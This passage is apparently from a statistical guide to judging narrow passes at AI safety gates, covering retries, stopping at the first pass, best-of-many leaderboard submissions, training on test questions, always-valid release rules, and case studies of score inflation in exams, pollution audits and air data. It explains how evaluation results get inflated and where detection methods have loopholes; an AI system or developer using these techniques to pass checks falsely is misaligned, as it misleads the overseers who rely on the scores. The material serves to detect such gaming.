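Many published studies can't rule out a large jump at their cutoff. Fitzgerald ran 45 tests on data from 36 publications that relied on a cutoff. In more than 44% of the tests, he could not rule out a 50% jump. To bring that share below 5%, he would have had to treat a 350% jump as practically zero. Across the studies, the average break was equivalent to a 26% upward jump.

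He takes these figures as a sign that meaningful manipulation is still widespread in such research. The 44% alone does not support that, because a small sample with no manipulation also fails an equivalence test. The average jump of 26% is better evidence, but it does not identify which studies are affected.

By McCrary's formula, ruling out a 50% jump at the line would take about 160 scores within one bandwidth on each side, even if the histogram were perfectly smooth. A developer with sixty cycles therefore cannot rule out a break, though it may be able to prove one.

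### Records without failures

These tests all compare scores on the two sides of the line, so they don't work on a log that contains only passes. The count at 80 may be high because somebody raised scores from 79, or because the scores form a smooth peak around 80 and the lower half is missing from the log.

The spread of the margins can still be informative if the standard error is known. Suppose a log contains ten passes, all within one standard error of the line. If a candidate's true score is exactly on the line, a passing score has a 68% chance of being this close, and the chance is lower for better candidates. If all ten candidates truly met the requirement and each score came from one independent attempt, the probability that all ten passes would be this narrow is at most 2%.

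If the true scores were one standard error below the line, the probability would be 21%, so the narrow margins would no longer be surprising. But candidates that weak pass only 16% of the time, so ten passes should come with about 53 failures. A reviewer can ask to see those failures. If the developer says there were none, chance is a poor explanation, and the reviewer has grounds to inspect how the scores came about.

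A score well above the pass line is less likely to have passed because of measurement error, but it may still be inflated. The better remedy is to log every attempt with its score, including failures and abandoned runs.

### A protocol for a gate

Safety gates typically produce few scores, so the binomial count is the most practical main test. A density test is worth adding once there are several hundred finely graded scores. The following steps guard against a misleading count.

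1. **Fix the window before looking at the scores.** One standard error on each side is a reasonable default, and in the sixty cycles it gives the scores from 78 to 81. A window of 79 and 80 alone would give a probability of 0.003, and one from 77 to 82 would give 0.002. The choice hardly matters here, but in a weaker record an analyst could search for the window that gives the desired answer.

2. **Test placebo lines.** Run the same count at scores where nothing changes for the developer, in windows that don't overlap the real one. If these also show breaks, the cause is probably rounding, the scoring scale or a steep slope.

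| Line | Two scores just short | Two scores just past | One-sided probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 (placebo) | 6 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 80 (pass line) | 3 | 19 | 0.0004 |
| 84 (placebo) | 10 | 8 | 0.76 |

3. **Pool gates by expressing margins in standard errors.** A margin of 2 points with a standard error of 4 becomes 0.5, and so does a margin of 100 milliseconds with a standard error of 200. Margins stay positive on the passing side, so tests where the lower score passes fit in without further adjustment. Five gates with 6 passes out of 8 near the line each have a probability of 0.145, while the pooled 30 out of 40 has one of 0.001. This assumes that the results are independent, which they are not if the same few models went through all five gates. Very short tests should stay out of the pool, because their possible scores may be unevenly placed around the line.

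4. **Correct for the number of lines tested.** An analyst who tests twenty independent lines at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of lines, which gives a limit of 0.25% for twenty. The count should include every line that the analyst examined, even those that produced nothing worth reporting. The result at 80 would survive this correction even if it were the most striking of a hundred lines.

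## Selection: retries and stopping at the first pass

Scores can bunch just above a pass line even when every score is recorded exactly as the test returned it. Choosing which scores count, or when to stop testing, is enough to cause this.

### Retries

Suppose a candidate has a true score of 78, the pass line is 80 and the standard error is 2 points. A single attempt passes only if luck adds at least 2 points, which has a probability of 0.16. If the attempt fails, the developer runs the test again. Five independent attempts all fail with probability 0.84⁵ = 0.42, so at least one passes with probability 0.58.

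The passing scores average about 81, with 58% within one point of the line and 86% within one standard error. The file shows a pass by about a point for a candidate whose true score is 2 points below the line.

The chance of at least one pass depends on the true score and the number of attempts:

| Attempts allowed | True score 76 | True score 78 | True score 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 84% |
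| 2 | 4% | 29% | 97% |
| 5 | 11% | 58% | over 99% |
| 10 | 21% | 82% | over 99% |

Good candidates gain little from retries because most of them pass the first time. If half of a developer's candidates have a true score of 78 and the other half have 82, the weaker half accounts for 16% of the passes with one attempt each and 37% with up to five.

Retries also produce a break at the line if the record keeps only the last score of each cycle. Suppose a candidate has a true score of 80 and so an even chance of passing each attempt. With two retries allowed, seven cycles in eight end in a pass, and scores just past the line are seven times as common as scores just short of it. Retries could therefore explain a break as large as the one in the sixty invented cycles, where the ratio was a little over six to one.

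These figures assume that the chance error is independent on each attempt. If half its variance comes from the choice of questions, which stays the same on a rerun, the probability of at least one pass in five attempts on the same question bank is 0.41 instead of 0.58.

The same problem arises when researchers retry experiments. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* models a researcher who tries up to k variations of an experiment, stops at the first significant result and reports only that one. With five independent experiments, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. *Big little lies*, a survey of p-hacking methods, credits De Groot with first describing p-hacking as a problem of multiple testing and selective reporting.

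### Stopping at the first pass

Now suppose the test has no measurement error and the candidate really improves. Each revision adds between 0 and 4 points, with every value equally likely, and work stops at the first score of 80 or more. The last revision began below 80 and added at most 4 points, so every passing score is within 4 points of the line.

Renewal theory, the branch of probability that deals with repeated random steps, gives the distribution of these margins. The distance by which a sum of steps first exceeds a level is its *overshoot*, which here is the margin. IISc's *Key Renewal Theorem and Applications*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, derives the formula for the wait until the next event in a series, which is mathematically the same problem. If the starting score is many revisions below the line,

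P(margin ≤ x) = (1/μ) ∫ (1 − F(t)) dt, from t = 0 to t = x

where μ is the average step and F(t) is the probability that a step is no larger than t. In this example μ = 2 and F(t) = t/4, so

P(margin ≤ x) = x/2 − x²/16

For x = 1, this gives about 44% of passes within 1 point of the line. Another 31% have margins between 1 and 2 points, 19% between 2 and 3, and 6% between 3 and 4. The average margin is the mean of the squared step divided by twice the mean step, (16/3) / 4, or about 1.3 points.

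Small margins are the most common because a step of any size can end just past the line, while only a large step can end far past it. This holds for any distribution of step sizes, as long as every step is upward.

The starting point has little effect on the average margin, which is 1.6, 1.3 or 1.4 points if work begins 1, 2 or 4 points below the line. *Uniform Lorden-type bounds for overshoot moments for standard exponential families* (Kalimulina and Kelbert, 2026) restates Lorden's inequality, which limits the average margin from any starting distance to at most the mean squared step divided by the mean step, or 2.7 points here.

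Revisions sometimes lower the score. Kalimulina and Kelbert allow for this, as long as the average change is positive. The formula for the average margin then uses the amount by which each new best score beats the previous best, instead of the change from each revision. By their bound, if the changes are spread evenly between −2 and +4 points, the long-run average margin is at most 1.8 points.

Stopping at the first pass is the strongest innocent explanation for many near passes. In this model, the developer revises a candidate until it meets the requirement and then stops, as most engineers would. The candidate truly meets the requirement, with no luck or hidden failure involved. If the revisions are small, nearly every pass is narrow. The surplus of near passes would also move with the line, so seeing it move does not rule out this explanation.

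It even fits the sixty invented cycles. If each revision adds a whole number of points from 0 to 8, all equally likely, the 43 passes should be distributed roughly as follows:

| Score | 80 | 81 | 82 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 86 | 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Observed | 11 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Explaining the gap at 78 and 79 also requires assuming that developers are less likely to give up when they are close to passing. A team has good reason to try another revision when its candidate is one point short, but may abandon a candidate that is five points short.

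A reviewer can check this explanation against the sizes of the revisions. If revisions typically added 0 to 20 points, only about 10% of passes should be within 1 point of the line, and a much larger share would need another cause. On a fresh test, candidates that passed because they really improved should score about the same again, whereas the candidate that passed on a retry should fall from 81 to 78 on average. Most developers both revise and retest, so a real record is likely to show a smaller fall.

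### Selective continuation in clinical trials

Selection can also happen before the gate, when a preliminary test determines which candidates reach it. Drug companies test a treatment on a small group of patients in phase II and on a larger group in phase III, and the US regulator bases its approval decisions mainly on phase III.

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, collected 12,621 p-values from 4,977 trials in the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The p-values are for primary outcomes, the main measures of whether a treatment worked. To compare the p-values, they converted each one into a z-score, where 1.96 marks significance at the 5% level.

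The z-scores did not spike just above 1.96, unlike those in earlier studies of academic journals. The local-polynomial test showed a significant break at that threshold only in phase III trials by smaller companies. Secondary outcomes, on which less depends, showed no meaningful break.

Colgate-Palmolive reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, probably meaning "0.05 or less". Adda and colleagues left these out because they would have produced a large, misleading spike at the line.

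In industry trials, the share of significant results rose from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III. In trials by universities, government agencies and other non-industry sponsors, it hardly changed (34.7% and 34.8%). The suspicious-looking rise in industry trials may have a legitimate cause, because companies have good reason to drop drugs that do badly in phase II. Further trials would be expensive and would expose volunteers to a treatment that is unlikely to help them. The researchers took four steps to measure the effect of this *selective continuation*.

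1. They read the protocols of the phase II trials and identified the main treatment in 1,773 of them.
2. They looked for later phase III trials of the same treatment for the same condition.
3. They estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the phase II z-score, allowing for trial size, medical condition and other factors.
4. They gave each phase II result a weight equal to its chance of continuing. The share of significant results in this weighted set is what phase III should show if selective continuation were the only cause.

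| Sponsor | Rise from phase II to phase III | Unexplained part | Share explained by selective continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 points | 3.4 points | about 85% |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 points | 18.4 points | 29% |

Selective continuation explained just over half of the rise across all industry trials. The unexplained part was 3.4 points at the largest companies, which was not statistically significant, and 18.4 points at the smaller companies, which was. This difference held under many other definitions of a large company, although the share explained ranged from 57% to 101% for large companies and from 19% to 44% for small ones.

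The method assumes that a drug's expected z-score in phase III equals the z-score of a similar phase II trial. This estimate could be too high, because the drugs that continue were partly lucky in phase II, or too low, because phase III trials are larger and a real effect gives a higher z-score in a larger trial. Together with the break at 1.96, the unexplained part suggests that some smaller companies withheld unfavourable results, but it does not measure misconduct, because the estimate could be wrong.

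Unlike retries, selective continuation raises a safety gate's pass rate without putting the extra passes next to the line. A developer that screens candidates in private before the official test may have a nearly perfect record and wide margins, but readers can learn little from these about how many candidates it rejected.

### Choosing the best of many submissions

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Visitors to the site vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits its models to the ranking.

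"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Meta tested another 16 on a separate ranking for models that process images. Developers could see the private results and choose which variant to publish.

Publishing the highest score biases the result even if all the variants are equally good, because the top variant was usually lucky. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

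The size of the bias is disputed. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the summary of the simulation reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from twenty. LMArena, which ran the ranking, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that both figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It adds that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so chance could explain the difference in their scores.

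That last point is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of chance difference. The intervals for the identical copies extended about 21 points on each side. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average. That excess is twice LMArena's estimate but far below the simulated gains, and more votes per variant would reduce it.

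When the variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and private testing does that. But the score used to pick the best variant is a biased estimate of its quality.

If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes after release. If the old votes stay in the calculation, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would leave about three fifths of the bias. The site's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and withdraw them. Scores from anonymous testing remain preliminary until enough fresh votes have arrived, but the policy does not include a number.

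### Reusing one test set

Retrying a test gives a model more chances to pass by luck, and that luck disappears on the next attempt. But when a developer repeatedly revises a model against the same questions, the luck can accumulate across revisions.

Suppose a candidate's true and recorded scores are both 78. The developer makes a small change that doesn't affect true quality but alters some of the answers, moving the recorded score up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer keeps the change if the recorded score rises and discards it if it falls. Each attempt raises the recorded score by about 0.4 points on average, so after five attempts it is about 80, while the true score is still 78. Later gains would be smaller, because new changes would also undo some of the lucky answers. This can happen without anyone looking at the questions or trying to cheat, because each decision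 to keep or discard a change passes information about the questions into the model.

Developers can also train a model on material from the test. Those who test privately on Chatbot Arena see some of this material, the questions that visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues trained several versions of a model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from Arena conversations. The version trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions in the style of the site, while the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little.

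LMArena replies that ArenaHard does not represent the live ranking because it has only 500 items and uses a language model as judge. The experiment therefore cannot show how far Arena scores would rise, but it is more relevant to safety gates, many of which also use a fixed set of questions and an automatic judge.

### Counting attempts and testing afresh

The first remedy is to record every attempt and take the number of attempts into account. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score, with no option to withdraw it, and limit each developer to a few private variants at a time, for example three.

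A higher pass line can compensate for allowing five attempts. Raising the line from 80 to about 81.7 limits the candidate with a true score of 78 to a 16% chance of passing in five attempts. A candidate with a true score of 82 still has a 98% chance, although it will need retries more often.

It is better still for the developer to commit to five independent attempts and use their mean, which reduces the standard error from 2 points to 0.9. The candidate at 78 then passes an unchanged line of 80 only 1.3% of the time, and the one at 82 passes 98.7% of the time.

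A log of all attempts also helps distinguish selection from falsified scores. In the retry model, the decision to stop comes after each score, so the histogram of all attempts is smooth across the pass line. The same is true in the stopping model if work starts well below the line. A break appears at the line only when the record keeps just one score per cycle. If the full log still shows a break, either attempts are missing or something changed the scores.

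Another remedy is to confirm each pass on questions that played no part in developing or choosing the candidate. The candidate at 78 has a 58% chance of passing within five attempts but only a 16% chance of passing one fresh test, so its overall chance falls to 9%. In the half-and-half mixture of candidates at 78 and 82, the weaker group's share of releases falls from 37% to 10%. The confirmation must be a single attempt, because retries would again raise the chance of a lucky pass.

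### Always-valid release rules

Sometimes nobody can fix the number of attempts in advance. An AI system that writes, tests and revises a program, for example, has to decide after each round whether to release the result. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows that releasing at the first favourable result is unsafe for any constant error rate. If a hopeless candidate has at least a 5% chance of looking good in each round, whatever happened before, its chance of being released is at least 63% within 20 rounds and approaches 100% as the rounds continue.

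Statisticians avoid this with an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often somebody looks at it. In a simple version for a gate with a pass line of 80%, the evidence starts at 1, and each fresh question multiplies it by 1.05 if the answer is right and by 0.8 if it is wrong. For a candidate with a true score of 80%, the average factor is 0.8 × 1.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. For a weaker candidate, the average factor is below 1. By Ville's inequality, the evidence for a candidate at or below 80% has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A developer can therefore check after every question and release the candidate when the evidence reaches 20, without raising the chance of a false pass above 5%.

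The drawback is more questions and more rejections near the line. A candidate with a true score of 88% needs about 185 questions on average, and one at 84% needs about 570. A candidate at 81% passes only about one time in five, even though it meets the requirement.

Cho and Sun adapt the idea to systems whose scores have no known distribution.

1. Collect a reference pool of wrong answers that nevertheless scored well on the test.
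2. Compare each new score S with the n scores in the pool: p = (1 + number of pool scores at least as high as S) / (n + 1). A small p means that few of these good-looking failures scored as well.
3. Convert p into a factor that is large when p is small and averages at most 1 for hopeless tasks, and multiply the evidence by it.
4. Release the current answer when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable rate of false release.

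They tried this on programming tasks with a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which wrote ten successive programs for each task. The release rule used the results of 30 tests, and 70 hidden tests showed whether a program was correct. On 30 tasks none of the ten programs was correct, so any release was an error. The other 148 tasks had at least one correct program.

For comparison, an entropy rule released a program when the model seemed confident in its output, and a stability rule released one when its test score was high and had stopped changing.

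| Rule | False releases on the 30 unsolved tasks | Releases on the 148 solved tasks | Average round of release on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 77% | 78% | 2.0 |
| Stability | 23% | 93% | 2.5 |
| E-process, α = 0.20 | 3% | 80% | 4.3 |
| E-process, α = 0.10 | 0% | 77% | 6.3 |
| E-process, α = 0.05 | 0% | 74% | 7.2 |

The e-process made far fewer false releases, but it took two to three times as many rounds and, at the stricter settings, released nothing for about a quarter of the solved tasks. Because there were only 30 unsolved tasks, the true false-release rate could be nearly 10% even with no false releases observed.

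One unsolved task shows a weakness in the method. The model wrote ten wrong programs that each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. The evidence grew by a factor of 1.185 each time and ended at 5.5, short of the 10 needed for release at α = 0.10. Cho and Sun present this as a success, but at the same rate the evidence would have passed 10 at the fourteenth program. Their guarantee requires that on a hopeless task, the next score is no more likely to be high than a random draw from the pool, whatever the earlier scores were. A system that repeats the same mistake on the same tests violates this condition, because each repetition is counted as new evidence although it adds none. Using new test questions in each round would give another chance to detect the mistake.

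## Gaming: altered scores and reports

Gaming inflates the score itself, unlike selection, which only involves choosing among honestly obtained scores. The simplest form is falsifying the record, such as when a marker adds two points to a failed exam or an inspector writes down a reading that nobody took. A developer can also game a test before it runs, for example by training a model on leaked questions.

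### Gaming, selection and honest effort

Suppose two candidates both have a true score of 78 and a recorded score of 81. One got 81 on its fifth attempt, which is selection. The other got 78, and somebody changed the record. A second marker checking the original answers would find 81 for the retried candidate and 78 for the one whose record was changed. Both candidates passed falsely and are equally risky to release, but limiting retries would prevent only the first false pass.

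People can also direct honest effort at a pass line. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that teachers under pressure from test results concentrate on pupils near a performance threshold. If those pupils learn more, their passes are genuine, whatever the teachers' motives.

Gaming is harder to identify when a team fixes the specific failures a test lists. Suppose a model answers 304 of 400 questions correctly, or 76%, and its true score is also 76%. The team repairs 20 of the 96 failures, which raises the recorded score to 81%. If each repair is a special rule for one question, the true score is still about 76% and the whole gain is gaming, even if the team acted in good faith. If the 20 failures had a common cause, such as misreading dates, and the team removed it, the true score may have risen as much as the recorded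 one.

Many real repairs probably fall in between. If the model's true score is now 78, two of the five points are genuine. Finding this out takes many new questions, because a fresh test of 400 cannot reliably distinguish 78 from 81. With 1,600 questions, the standard error falls from about 2 points to 1. The problem disappears only when the test covers everything that matters, like a checklist of required documents, because fixing the listed failures is then what the gate requires.

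### The New York Regents exams

High-school students in New York State had to pass *Regents exams*, scored from 0 to 100, in five core subjects to graduate. A score of 65 in each subject counted towards the standard diploma, and 55 towards a lower one that the state was phasing out. Teachers at the student's own school marked the papers. In maths and science, the state required every paper that scored from 60 to 64 to be marked again, with different teachers rating the open-ended answers. Principals could order the same for papers that scored from 50 to 54.

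Dee and colleagues analysed 1,629,910 core exams that 514,632 New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. The scores spiked at 55 and 65, and fewer than expected fell just below. The researchers accounted for two innocent causes before treating the spikes as manipulation. They kept only each student's first attempt in a subject, so retakes could not produce the spikes. They also corrected for spikes created by the charts that convert raw marks into final scores. On one exam, 1,820 students scored 77, about twice as many as scored 76 or 78, because two raw marks converted to 77.

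They then estimated the expected distribution much as Chetty and colleagues had for Danish incomes, except that they could place the window in advance using the marking rules.

1. The window starts at 60 for the line at 65, and at 50 for the line at 55, because schools re-marked papers from those scores upwards.
2. It ends at the highest score that a failing paper could reach with one more mark on an open-ended answer. In maths and science this is usually the pass line itself. In English, one more essay mark typically adds four points and turns a 63 into a 67, so the window is longer.
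3. The expected counts come from a sixth-degree polynomial, with a separate curve for each exam and date.
4. The average of the missing mass below the line and the excess mass at or just above it gives the number of inflated scores.

The missing and excess mass were about equal without any adjustment to the curve, which suggests that the window was in the right place. By this estimate, teachers had inflated 5.7% of all the exams (roughly 93,000 papers) and 43.9% of the exams within the window.

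The scores don't fit well with the innocent explanation that the surplus came from the rule on second marking, which corrected errors in papers just below the line but not in those just above it. Honest corrections would have moved papers down as well as up and spread them over several scores. In maths and science, almost all the surplus was at exactly 55 and 65, and the distribution was smooth just below 50. In English, one extra essay mark takes a 60 to 64, so honest corrections should have partly refilled the gap at 64, but that gap was, if anything, slightly larger than those at neighbouring scores.

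The city's maths and English tests for younger pupils also had important cutoffs, but the state marked them centrally, and their scores showed no break at the cutoffs. High stakes at a fixed cutoff were therefore not enough to cause a break.

The strongest evidence came when the marking rules changed. In February 2011, newspapers published analyses of the suspicious scores, and in May the state banned schools from re-marking papers near the pass line. New York City then tried central marking, in which teachers from other schools scored the papers. About half of the high schools took part in June 2012 and all of them did in 2013, while the pass line stayed at 65.

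| Exam date | Share inflated, schools that joined the 2012 trial | Share inflated, other schools |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010: local marking, re-marking allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| June 2011: local marking, re-marking banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| June 2012: central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| June 2013: central marking everywhere | none detectable | none detectable |

These percentages are shares of the exam papers in the window around 65. The fall in 2011 may be partly due to the publicity as well as the ban. The 2012 comparison is cleaner because both groups of schools had been through the same scandal and ban, and inflation vanished only where outsiders did the marking. The city did not choose the trial schools at random, but their earlier exam results were not significantly different from those of the other schools. No school tried central marking without the ban, so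 nobody knows whether it would have worked.

Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers probably inflated scores to spare their students the consequences of a narrow failure. A reviewer who looks for gaming only where somebody stands to profit would have missed this. Pressure on schools does not explain the inflation, which was higher before the national and city accountability systems began (60.0% of papers in the window) than afterwards (42.4%). In an experiment that tied staff bonuses partly to exam results, schools with the bonus inflated 41.3% and schools without it 44.2%. The inflation depended more on which teachers a school had. Nearly all of the earlier inflation in a subject persisted where the school's teachers in that subject had all stayed, and almost none did where they had all left.

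The researchers compared students with scores around the line before and after the reforms, using higher-scoring students to allow for other changes over time. After the reforms, the share who passed at the first attempt fell by 27.2 percentage points and the share who graduated fell by 4.6. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an estimate that an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 points. The estimated effect on the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma was a fall of 9.8 points, with a standard error of 5.1, which is just short of significant at the 5% level.

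The two effects concern different students. Of those who failed because inflation had ended, about 17% never graduated but would have done so with an inflated score. About 10% studied more, passed a retake and went on to advanced courses they would otherwise have skipped. About half retook the exam and earned the ordinary diploma, and the remaining 23% would not have graduated either way. Many of the inflated scores therefore belonged to students who could reach the standard only after more study, and passing them early removed their reason to do that study.

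### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The histogram of Regents scores was persuasive because the researchers knew the marking rules in detail. Reports on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar pile-up, but it had more possible explanations. The suspicious readings there were just below the limit, because lower readings pass.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the state regulator. An audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average for an audit. At that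 price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half of the plants came under a reformed system, and the rest kept the existing one as the control group.

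In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for suspended particles in chimney gases, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. Duflo and colleagues point out two explanations that do not involve lying. Plants may cut pollution just enough to comply, since cutting further costs money. Or the regulator may have set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, true reports would produce much the same histogram.

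Repeat measurements could distinguish these explanations from false reporting. Engineering colleges that never audited this class of plant made unannounced visits, called *backchecks*, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. They found only 19% of the control plants in the band just below the limit and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did.

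Some invented readings did not hide violations. The backchecks also found more very low values than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a narrow pass was easier than documenting a wide one.

The backchecks leave one loophole. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters for the auditor and switched them off afterwards. The auditor's low reading would then have been accurate for that day. The experiment helps to rule this out as the main explanation, because it changed the auditors' incentives in four ways while plants still knew when the auditor was coming:

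- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors closest to the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Plants in the reformed group had at least as much reason to prepare for a visit, since they could no longer pick a lenient auditor. Yet their auditors reported more pollution, and their reports came much closer to the backchecks:

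| Share of plants between 75% and 100% of the particle limit | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the reformed one, so better auditors joining the reform cannot explain that difference.

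The plants also cut their pollution in response to more honest measurement. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the highest 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The reductions were concentrated among the worst polluters, for whom the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

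The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Pay for accuracy may have contributed, since reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, just when that pay began, but the researchers had not randomized that step separately.

### Chinese air-quality records

Often there is no second measurement or experiment. From 2000, large Chinese cities published a daily air pollution index, and a day at or below 100 counted as a "blue-sky day". To qualify for a national environmental award, a city needed at least 80% blue-sky days in a year from 2003, and 85% from 2007. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012) describes these rules and found a break at 100 in the index values of 37 cities. Steven Andrews, an environmental consultant, found that Chengdu had 52 days just under the cutoff in 2007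 and none just over it, according to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*.

In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) used the underlying daily concentrations for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They found a break at the cutoff for PM10, the coarser of the commonly measured airborne particles, in about half of the cities. They found no evidence of a break for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide. This pattern fits manipulation, because PM10 was usually the pollutant that kept a day from qualifying, so reporting lower levels of the others would have helped a city little.

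Cities could also reduce pollution for a few days by closing factories or banning cars. Ghanem and Zhang don't count this as manipulation, since the air really is cleaner. They argue that such measures may bunch readings below the cutoff but should not cause a break there, because officials cannot control the concentration precisely. But they do count hiding bad readings as manipulation, as well as falsifying them. Hiding bad readings is selection rather than gaming, and a break at the cutoff could come from either.

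As a partial substitute for measuring again, they paired cities in the same province with similar geography and compared their reported pollution on days with similar visibility and weather. If both cities reported honestly, their readings should have had the same distribution. Signs of manipulation were more likely on clear days with little wind. Residents have less reason to doubt a good reading on a clear day, and pollution doesn't disperse without wind. The method cannot identify which city in a pair altered its data, and it assumes that visibility is a good guide to pollution.

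Ghanem and Zhang call their own evidence suggestive and say that independent measurements would be the best check. The American embassy in Beijing had its own monitor from 2008, but it measured finer particles that China did not yet regulate. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang later estimated, in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (2020), that manipulation accounted for between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days, depending on the year. These estimates come from a statistical model of what the readings should have been, whereas the Gujarat figures come from measurements at the plants.

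### Choosing what to measure again

A reviewer of a safety gate can usually do better than the researchers in China, because the candidate still exists and can be tested again. The information gained from a second measurement depends on which parts of the first one it repeats.

| What the reviewer repeats | What a lower result may reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The marking of the original answers | Altered or generous scores | Lucky attempts, leaked questions, narrow repairs |
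| The test, with new questions | Altered scores, luck, leaked questions or narrow repairs | Which of these raised the score; special preparation for an announced test |
| The test, with new questions and no warning | Special preparation, as well as the other causes | Which cause raised the score |

Re-marking takes little effort if the developer has kept the original answers, and it is the only one of these checks that isolates altered scores. It should include papers on both sides of the line. Re-marking only the near failures, as New York did, gives markers another chance to pass them and misses generous marks just above the line.

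Fresh tests work better for a group of near passes than for a single one. In the sixty invented cycles, the 19 passes at 80 or 81 averaged 80.4. If each candidate takes a new test with a standard error of 2 points, the new average has a standard error of about 0.5. Candidates whose true scores averaged 78 would fall about five standard errors short of the old average. A small drop is normal, since any group of passes tends to include some lucky ones. A large drop shows that the passes were unreliable, and re-marking the original answers can then help show whether somebody altered the scores.

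Random checks can also discourage gaming. If each report has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 89% chance of having at least one checked. A single mismatch proves little because a plant's emissions vary from day to day. The Gujarat scheme therefore judged auditors on their average error across nine pollutants. Duflo and colleagues warn that the scheme's benefits might fade over a longer period if backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

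## Margin analysis: comparing the distance to the line with the error

A narrow pass can be false even if nobody altered the score and the developer tested only once, because a candidate whose true performance is below the line can still pass by luck. The chance of this depends mainly on the margin and the standard error, so a reviewer can estimate it from the test report alone.

### From a margin to a false-pass probability

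Suppose a candidate answers 328 of 400 independent questions correctly, or 82%, and the pass line is 80%.

1. State the margin: 82 − 80 = 2 points.
2. Estimate the standard error: √(0.82 × 0.18 / 400) = 0.019, or 1.9 points.
3. Divide the margin by the standard error: z = 2 / 1.92 = 1.04.
4. Turn the ratio into a probability: P(false pass) = Φ(−z), the share of a normal distribution that lies more than z standard deviations below its mean. Here it is about 15%.
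5. Record the ratio for every cycle, so that a trend becomes visible.

| Margin / standard error | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.64 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false pass | 50% | 31% | 16% | 5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

The fourth step assumes that nobody knew anything about the candidate before the test. Usually somebody does. Suppose tests of the previous version, together with the usual change between versions, put the candidate at 78, give or take 2 points. The standard way to combine the two estimates is to weight each by 1 divided by its squared error:

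(78 × 0.25 + 82 × 0.27) / (0.25 + 0.27) ≈ 80.1

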